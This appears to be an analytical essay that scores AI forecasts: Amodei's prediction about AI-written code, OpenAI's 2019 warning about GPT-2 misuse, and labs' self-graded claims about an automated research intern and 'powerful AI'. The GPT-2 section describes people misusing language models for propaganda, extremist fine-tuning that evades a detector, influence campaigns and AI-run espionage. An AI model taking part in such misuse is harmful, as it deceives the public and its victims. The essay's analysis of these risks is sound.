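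| Date | Months after the forecast | Code counted | AI's share | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5 before | New code at Google | More than 25% | Pichai |
| Before February 2025 | 1 or more before | Merged code at Anthropic | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | 6 | Code "written at Anthropic" | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | 7 | Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Greenblatt |
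| October 2025 | 7 | Code at Anthropic and some customers | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Amodei |
| Autumn 2025 | 6 to 8 | New code at Google | 50% | Google |
| January 2026 | 10 | Code across Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code |
| January 2026 | 10 | Code across Anthropic | 70–90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| April 2026 | 13 | New code at Google | 75% | Google |
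| April 2026 | 13 | Pull requests at one mid-sized software firm | About 90% | He and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 14 | Merged code at Anthropic | More than 80% | Anthropic |

The companies almost certainly count AI-written code differently. Google reported more than 25% in October 2024, while Anthropic's share was still in the low single digits some months later. It's hard to believe that Anthropic's engineers were using AI so much less. The two January figures for Anthropic also conflict. Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months, which may have influenced his view of the rest of the company. The spokesperson's range deserves more weight, but it is too wide to show whether the company had reached 90% by then.

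### What the miss costs

Greenblatt turns "three to six months" into a probability by assuming that Amodei's median was about four and a half months. This puts the chance that the prediction would come true by the six-month mark at around 65%. For comparison, a hypothetical sceptic might have given it 20% in March 2025.

AI was not writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code by September 2025, so Amodei gave a probability of 35% to what happened and the sceptic gave 80%. On the log score, the gap between them is

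$$\log_2\frac{0.80}{0.35} \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

The Brier penalties are 0.65² = 0.42 for Amodei and 0.20² = 0.04 for the sceptic. The difference in their log scores means that the outcome was about 2.3 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Amodei's, so a listener who had trusted the two equally should now trust the sceptic a little over twice as much. This counts against Amodei, but a single forecast shouldn't settle which of them to trust.

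The penalty also depends on how much confidence a grader hears in "I think we'll be there".

| Probability read into Amodei's words | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Bits lost to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 1.51 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.32 | 3.00 |

Greenblatt says he had expected the forecast to fail, and guesses he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit". On the six-month question alone, this implies he would have given the forecast slightly less than a 30% chance of coming true. But he made this guess after the result was known, so it is weaker evidence than a probability published in March would have been.

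A grader who switches to the best-teams reading can't simply reverse the result in Amodei's favour, because the sceptic's 20% was a forecast for the whole company. If asked whether at least one team would reach 90%, the sceptic would surely have given a much higher probability, and the two forecasts would have been closer together.

In October 2025, Greenblatt forecast that a reasonable version of the 90% mark would arrive between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei spoke. In the fourteenth month, Anthropic's conservative count was still "more than 80%". Greenblatt's forecast was much closer than Amodei's, but it may also have been slightly too early.

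### The case for Amodei, and the case against

The strongest point in Amodei's favour is that Claude was writing little code when he spoke, and he foresaw the steep rise that followed. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits until the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. A forecast that the share would stay there would have missed Greenblatt's October estimate by about 45 percentage points, while Amodei's missed it by 40. His timing for merged code at Anthropic was wrong by months rather than years.

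He also complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that people had misread his forecast that AI would write 90% of the code as a claim that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He said the two claims were "worlds apart" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The 2025 transcript supports him on this point, because he had listed the work that programmers would keep. But that distinction doesn't answer the main criticism. The Information's columnists called the forecast a failure because AI wasn't writing 90% of the code.

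The criticism of Amodei is mostly about what he said afterwards. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. A month later, he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", and "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first statement, and Greenblatt doesn't blame them, since Amodei never clearly withdrew it.

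Amodei did not concede the point to Patel several months later either. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic as one of them. He may have been right about Anthropic by then, but he was still counting a prediction that came true late as correct.

Greenblatt is more worried by this reluctance than by the forecast. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making AI progress look fast, and it asks the public to trust what it reports about the dangers of its models. If its chief executive won't admit a small and fairly harmless error about code, people have less reason to expect the company to promptly admit a more serious one, for example if its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 turns out to be wrong.

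Two later accounts of the forecast make it look less late than it was. Amodei told Patel that he had made it "eight or nine months ago", when about eleven months had passed, and Fortune gave the window as six to nine months instead of three to six. Both could be honest mistakes.

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic, among other things, to publish a specific figure for AI-written code and explain how it had measured it. Anthropic did both in a June 2026 essay, and explained in a footnote why the figure was lower than its leaders' public estimates. The footnote is the closest thing to a correction, but it doesn't mention the March 2025 forecast.

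### Why the share of code is a weak measure

Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, then adopts an AI tool that adds 900 lines a day of extra tests and one-off scripts nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, though people still type 100 lines a day. If a second team lets AI write 90 of its usual 100 daily lines, it also reports 90%, but it produces no more code than before. The percentage is the same whether a team has lots of new code or much less typing to do, and it doesn't measure whether the team is building better software.

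Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blog's verdict on the forecast, makes a similar point. A year after Amodei spoke, the blog's author thought that AI might well be writing more than 90% of new lines worldwide, though he offered no data. He thought Amodei was wrong to imply that AI would replace lines people would otherwise have written, because much of AI's code was going into apps and services that nobody would have made without it. As an extreme example, Patel told Amodei in their interview that compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs. Amodei agreed that the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity, and called his own 90% mark "a very weak criterion".

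Anthropic's measures of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months before.

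These estimates can all be roughly right if they refer to different things. A person may write code several times faster while the company as a whole speeds up only slightly, because coding is one task among many. If a task took up one-sixth of all the work and AI reduced its time to zero, everything would get done 20% faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest.

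The best direct comparison of AI's share of code with developers' output comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers at one firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months, with the help of AI. AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90% over the study period. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

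Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and removed company-wide trends by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

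AI clearly replaced human typing at this firm. If 10% of each developer's 44.3 monthly pull requests had no AI label, a developer was producing only about four a month without AI, down from around 21. But replacing four-fifths of that work did not give the firm five times the output. The researchers also checked whether engineers had inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. They could not measure the value of the added code.

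Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, each handling about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Engineers had to undo changes at the same rate as before, which is mildly reassuring, though this measure misses many kinds of defect. The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

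*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains shrink even more between writing code and publishing software. The study used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Matching reduces the risk of crediting AI for increases in activity that were already under way.

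Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that people can install. In four large app stores, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

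Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other, so the human stages hold everything else back. They summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on AI-assisted code *A* and human work *H*, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

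If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises it to about 1.26, and adding even more code has almost no further effect. The equal weights are only an illustration, and Demirer and colleagues apply the idea to several stages in a row. But the example shows how the share of AI-written code could rise from 90% to 99% with almost no effect on what a company ships.

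This study relies mainly on public projects, so it provides little evidence about the private software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only indirectly. New apps may also need more time to find users. Even so, its results agree with He and colleagues' finding that a huge increase in AI-written code can come with a much smaller increase in output.

### From lines of code to whole tasks

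Amodei described to Patel a series of increasingly demanding milestones. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It then does 90%, and later 100%, of today's software engineering tasks from end to end, including testing features and writing memos. The last milestone is a 90% fall in demand for engineers, which he also expects to happen.

His newer forecasts concern whole tasks, which are a better measure of automation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all software engineering work from start to finish, according to Nolan. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027. A few weeks later, he told Patel that he expected end-to-end coding in "one or two years". This moves the latest date to early 2028, so the two forecasts need separate entries.

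The evidence from the first half of 2026 is mixed. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also wrote that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals and that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

Others in the industry still use the older measure. In January, Cherny expected most of the industry to report figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", which is too vague to score. Meta was aiming to match Google's 75% by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). This is a goal, and managers can reach it by telling staff to use AI tools for more of their work, whether or not the company ships anything more.

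## The feared misuse of GPT-2, judged at different dates

OpenAI's best-known warning had no deadline, unlike Amodei's failed forecast about code, so the verdict on it depends on the year in which someone judges it. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), along with the training data and training code.

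### What the warning said

OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or fake posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money

OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of these misuses, and it allowed for others it couldn't yet anticipate. It said only that it could imagine them, which is a weaker claim than saying they could happen. The closest it came to a firm claim was that new ways of generating text, images, audio and video were together making disinformation cheaper, and it gave no figure for that either.

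Popular accounts often overstate OpenAI's warning. The Decoder, for example, reported that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release lightly, but those words do not appear in the announcement. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

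Nor does the decision to withhold the model show that OpenAI thought serious misuse was likely. Let *p* be the probability of serious misuse after a full release, *H* the harm it would do, *C* the cost of withholding the model, and *r* the share of the risk that withholding would remove. Withholding is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{rH}$$

Suppose serious misuse of a model would do 50 times as much harm as withholding the model would, and withholding it would remove only a fifth of the risk because other groups can build the same model. Withholding then makes sense if the probability of serious misuse is above 10%, so a company could sensibly hold back a model even if it thought such misuse probably wouldn't happen.

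People who disagree about whether the warning came true are often judging different claims. One is that people would misuse GPT-2 itself. Another is that they would misuse models of its kind, including later, better ones. A third is that the misuses OpenAI listed would come before any others. OpenAI never stated the third claim, but its later preparations show which misuses it expected most.

### Nine months of tests

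In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It had released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. The 355 million version followed in May, the 774 million version in August, and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

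*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its research partners learned in those months. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study, a person selected the better samples, as a propagandist might. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

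A second study used no human editor. Each model wrote 300 stories from the opening sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

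| Model | Average credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 is about 3 out of 4 on each question. The smallest of these models did significantly worse than the other two, but the gap between the two largest was small enough to be due to chance. The 774-million-parameter version was already public, so OpenAI took this small gap as a reason to publish the full model too. The stories were far from perfect. One reader complained that theirs described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that the author wasn't human.

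OpenAI also trained a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the texts were machine-written. At that accuracy, most of the posts it flagged would be false alarms if machine-written posts were rare. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of 10,000 online posts and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. About five in six flagged posts would then be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its detector also did worse on short texts, and many social media posts are short.

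Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism and extremism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2. They trained separate versions further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, then had each one complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The versions soon reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, though the white supremacist one attacked Christianity for a few lines. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

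These experiments show that GPT-2 could produce believable propaganda, but not whether anyone would use it that way. To find out, OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly without much technical understanding, and that these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no working code and no misuse. In November it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

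By then OpenAI had already revised its view of how soon misuse would come. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled attackers "are not as immediate as we previously thought". They were more cautious about governments and sophisticated criminals, whose work rarely appears on public forums. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

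### Did the precaution prevent the harm?

In November 2019, the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 could have meant either that the fears were unfounded or that the precaution had worked. GPT-2 offers an unusual chance to distinguish these explanations because other groups copied the model and OpenAI then released it.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, the chip company NVIDIA trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 but, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to prove that it was feasible, so anyone determined to misuse a model like GPT-2 could get one about three months before OpenAI's full release.

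If withholding the model had been preventing a wave of misuse, the wave should have started soon after one of these releases. OpenAI had seen no sign of it by November. Five years later, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and co-wrote the original warning, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, that most of the misuse on the list came far later and involved significantly better systems. Because OpenAI did release GPT-2, a grader can score the claim about that model instead of recording "condition not met". The claim was wrong, at least for misuse on a scale that outsiders would notice.

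This test is imperfect because staged release may have given researchers and online platforms enough time to prepare, so that the full model did less harm in November than it would have in February. But the defences developed in those months look too modest to explain several years with little apparent misuse. OpenAI judged that its detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Other developers had also held back models, so the precaution extended beyond OpenAI, but the release of the copy from Brown had already undermined it.

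The warning may even have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Solaiman and colleagues believed that forum users were discussing misuse because of the media attention that followed the announcement. Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 also spurred other groups to build and release similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible for the Brown students, who wanted to make a point. It fits less well with Grover, a fake-news generator that Clark also names, because its developers themselves withheld the larger versions at first.

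### Critics and defenders of the decision

Many researchers objected at once. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Packt Hub collected similar posts. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since other researchers couldn't reproduce its results without the model. Mark Riedl thought the work was good but less important than withholding it made it look.

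The critics have a mixed record too. Those who thought the danger was exaggerated were right about GPT-2, but those who thought the model was nothing special were wrong, because OpenAI built GPT-3 and then ChatGPT largely by scaling up the same approach. Someone who dismissed the whole warning in 2019 would have predicted the next year better than someone who accepted it, but would have predicted the next five years less well.

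The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. On this view, researchers had to start considering possible misuse of their work before publishing it.

By August 2019 the debate had moved on to whether staged release achieved anything. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Cohen, who argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying. He thought models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output.

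OpenAI's experiments support only part of this argument. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from detectors based on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, than from ones based on GPT-2 models of the same size. But the detectors needed examples of GPT-2's writing, and those trained on larger models' output generally worked better. OpenAI had published examples from all four versions in May, so outside researchers could work on detection without the full model, but they couldn't easily study how attackers might modify it.

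Others defended staged release as practice for more dangerous models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the approach wasn't very useful for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Clark similarly argued that if the field ever built AI with general human abilities, it would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had used staged release for Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

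Toby Shevlane studied the episode in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. He found that OpenAI's staff weren't confident about GPT-2's risks, but predicted that a tested procedure for releasing risky models would become more important as AI improved. That prediction has held up much better than any expectation that people would soon misuse GPT-2.

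Shevlane was less optimistic that the procedure could work, because it relied on every other group that could build such a model also holding back. That was a lot to expect from a scattered research community in which each project builds on the last and many groups could afford to train GPT-2. OpenAI also had to choose between limiting the model's spread and letting more researchers study its risks, and it chose to limit the spread.

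The cost of training has since fallen so far that nobody could have contained the model for long. Clark cites an estimate of about $50,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, and his rough calculation for 2024 is $250 to $500. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the 2024 cost at around $20. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release. The paper also describes a failed attempt in 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering limited access.

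### What people did with later models

The verdicts on the three claims separate as the date of judgment moves later:

| Date of judgment | People would misuse GPT-2 itself | People would misuse models of this kind | The listed misuses would come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Not so far, though some people discussed it | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| March 2022 | No new evidence | Hit | Partial: spam appeared, but influence campaigns did not dominate |
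| June 2024 | Miss | Hit, but later and milder than OpenAI expected | Miss on the most disruptive use |
| Late 2025 | Miss | Hit | All four had appeared, alongside misuses not on the list |

The evidence for 2022 comes from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Since June 2020, OpenAI had let outside developers use GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor, through an API, an online service that kept the model on OpenAI's own computers. The company had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. It had been especially concerned about influence operations, which are organised, covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

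OpenAI instead caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. Only spam was on the 2019 list. OpenAI admits that it failed to anticipate some of these misuses, and that it anticipated others but didn't expect them to be so common. Its error was partly in judging which misuses would be most common, which can't be seen from a list that only names possible harms.

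OpenAI had also misjudged how an influence campaign would work. Earlier campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. In a trial, these limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the bigger danger.

The 2022 account is limited evidence because OpenAI gave no count for each type of misuse, so outsiders can't check how rare influence operations were. OpenAI could also see only what happened on its own service, which skilled propagandists had good reason to avoid because it was monitored for propaganda. As with GPT-2, restricting access may therefore have prevented the misuse OpenAI had warned about. This is harder to determine for GPT-3, because OpenAI never lifted the restriction by publishing the model.

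In his 2024 retrospective, Clark wrote that everything on the list had happened, but that the misuse OpenAI saw as "imminent and significant" was further away than it thought and, so far, less significant. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably the mass production of low-grade text to make money, which wasn't on the list. The word "imminent" suggests that OpenAI's staff believed in 2019 that misuse was close, even though their announcement gave no date. Clark was recalling this five years later, but his account is more believable because it counts against him.

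His claim that everything on the 2019 list happened deserves less credit, because the list set no minimum scale. A single fake article or phishing message would be enough to confirm an item.

Clark says OpenAI got the timing wrong because its staff had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, and few organisations had as much skill or money. Misuse grew once products such as ChatGPT made the models easy for anyone to use. OpenAI did test fake news, but Clark regrets that it ran no experiment on impersonation.

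But OpenAI had recognized the importance of ease of use by November 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues warned that someone would eventually build a simple public service for generating text, that it could enable unskilled people to do harm, and that the date was hard to predict. Seven months later OpenAI began offering its own API, though it controlled who could use it and how. The November report was a better forecast than the earlier announcement because it described what would have to change before misuse became common.

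The labs' own threat reports provide most of the later evidence. In May 2024, OpenAI described several influence campaigns that had used its models and judged that none had achieved much impact (reported in Defense One, 2024). The uses included analysing the sentiment of large numbers of social media posts and creating tags for one group's website. That October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January.

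The remaining misuses on the list also appeared. BABL AI's *OpenAI Report Details Campaigns to Disrupt Malicious Use of AI* describes ten case studies, some involving fake news articles and social media comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes people who automated the writing of false résumés, with invented work histories and references, and used the model to answer questions during live job interviews. These reports can show that a type of misuse exists but not how common it is, because they include only the cases a lab catches and chooses to publish.

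By late 2025, some of the most serious reports of misuse involved hacking. In October, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. The next month, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI. OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses included phishing, a common way into a victim's computer, but not break-ins carried out by the model itself. OpenAI had also allowed for misuses it couldn't yet anticipate, but that caveat would have fit any outcome, so it isn't evidence of foresight.

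## Forecasts of automated AI research that labs grade themselves

Outsiders had some chance of checking OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because anyone can search the internet for fake articles and spam. They have much less chance of checking a lab's forecast of how much of its own research AI will do, because the lab holds nearly all the evidence. The lab usually also announces whether its forecast came true.

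### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to automate the company's research, with an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Altman presented both as goals. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote in a post covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On the livestream he had said only "we think it is plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. But a columnist at The Information called Pachocki's dates a "very specific prediction". Because "plausible" could mean 20% or 70%, the intern counts as a goal with a vague forecast, which can't be given a Brier score.

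OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September 2026, said that "according to our measurements" the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The claim may still be true, but its weight as evidence depends on whether OpenAI chose the definition before it knew the result.

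It did so only in part:

| Date | Speaker | What the intern would be |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman | An "automated AI research intern" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | A system that can take on tasks "that would take a person a few days" |
| About six months before the deadline | Pachocki | A system that works on specific technical ideas and needs closer instructions than a full researcher |
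| September 2026 | OpenAI | A system for well-defined tasks, under human direction, including some that take a few days |

Pachocki gave the length of the tasks in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), five months after OpenAI announced the goal and almost six months before it claimed success. He said on a podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, that an intern and a researcher differ in how long the system can work alone and how specific its task has to be. He didn't expect anyone to be able to tell a system simply to "solve alignment" that year. So the "well-defined" qualifier predates OpenAI's claim of success.

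OpenAI never said in advance how often the intern had to succeed on tasks lasting days, or how much help it could have. Depending on these criteria, OpenAI could have declared success in the spring or could still be waiting to.

### What OpenAI measured

Most of OpenAI's figures describe how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was above $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, they had run for less time in total than humans worked.

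eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* argued that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. This is right, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds something.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway. A drop in requests for help is more persuasive. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team ended its help sessions because attendance had fallen. People have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting answers elsewhere. But this shows that agents are good at fixing broken experiments, which is only part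 of an intern's job.

The evidence that most closely matches the definition is how often agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long each would take a person, then used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. During the last six months, however, over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention.

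An intern's tasks can be several times longer than that. Suppose the need for help arises at a constant rate, and that half of all six-hour tasks get through without any. The chance that a task of *t* hours needs no intervention is then

$$P(\text{no intervention}) = 2^{-t/6}$$

For three eight-hour days, this gives 2⁻⁴, or about 6%. The real figure could be much better if people step in mostly at the start to explain what they want, or if the latest models need less help than the six-month average suggests. It could also be worse, because OpenAI said *over* half. The longest tasks for which OpenAI described the amount of human help in words were 4–8 hours long, while its definition refers to days.

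The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, as often happens in open-ended research. And researchers choose what to delegate, so if they learn which requests an agent handles well, the success rate will go up even if the agent doesn't improve.

OpenAI was open about much of this. It called its measurements preliminary, reported the interventions itself, and wrote that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced. Pachocki was also cautious in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he said AI could do a week's worth of experimental coding in a weekend, but that he wouldn't let it design a whole system. OpenAI deserves credit for these admissions because they make its own claim less impressive.

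By its own account, the lab therefore met its intern forecast on time, but under a definition that is easy to meet. Because the definition says "can", the system only has to complete some tasks that take a few days, with a person directing it. For anyone who took "automated" in 2025 to mean that the system would usually work alone for days, the claim is unproven.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's best-known forecast covers far more than research. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects statements about AI, quotes him as saying "I think it could come as early as 2026", though he added that it could also take much longer.

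In March 2025, Anthropic advised the White House on AI policy. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it used stronger wording: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this view to Amodei's essay, although Amodei had written only that such systems could emerge that soon.

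If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the end of March 2027, the essay and the submission would receive no penalty, because both use the word "could". The web page uses "we expect", which implies a probability above 50%, so its Brier penalty would exceed 0.25 and its log penalty would exceed one bit. Quoting only the web page would make Anthropic look more confident than it does in its fuller documents, and quoting only the essay would hide that the company left the hedge out of the web page.

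The submission also makes a firmer, unhedged forecast that has attracted less attention: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The deadline for this forecast is 20 January 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. He thought there was "a decent chance" of the shorter timing and a very strong chance that it would come in the next few years. Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a warning that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years.

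One to two years from the essay's publication is January 2027 to January 2028. His earliest date had moved from sometime in 2026 to January 2027, although he introduced the new range with "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace". A forecast of "one to two years" can be tested only if the date it was made is recorded, because the same forecast can be repeated for a decade.

The definitions differ as well. The White House got four requirements, while Amodei's essays have two more, about scale and teamwork. His essays also set a higher standard for intelligence. A system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, whereas the submission accepts one that matches them. The evidence by December 2026 looks like this:

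| Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability across most disciplines | By January 2026 AI was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, according to Amodei; Pachocki reported minor but useful research ideas that spring | Partly met, and strongest in mathematics |
| Use of every interface a remote worker has | Agents at OpenAI write code, launch experiments and repair research infrastructure | Largely met for access; the essays also demand more skill than the best humans have |
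| Independent work for hours, days or weeks | Chen and colleagues' alignment agents ran for up to 48 hours; most successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI involved some help | Met for hours, partly for days, unproven for weeks |
| Control of laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | A model that can run code can operate equipment that accepts software commands | Possible in principle; reliability unproven |
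| Millions of copies working at 10–100 times human speed (essays only) | Amodei linked the number to the computing clusters expected around 2027 | Unproven |
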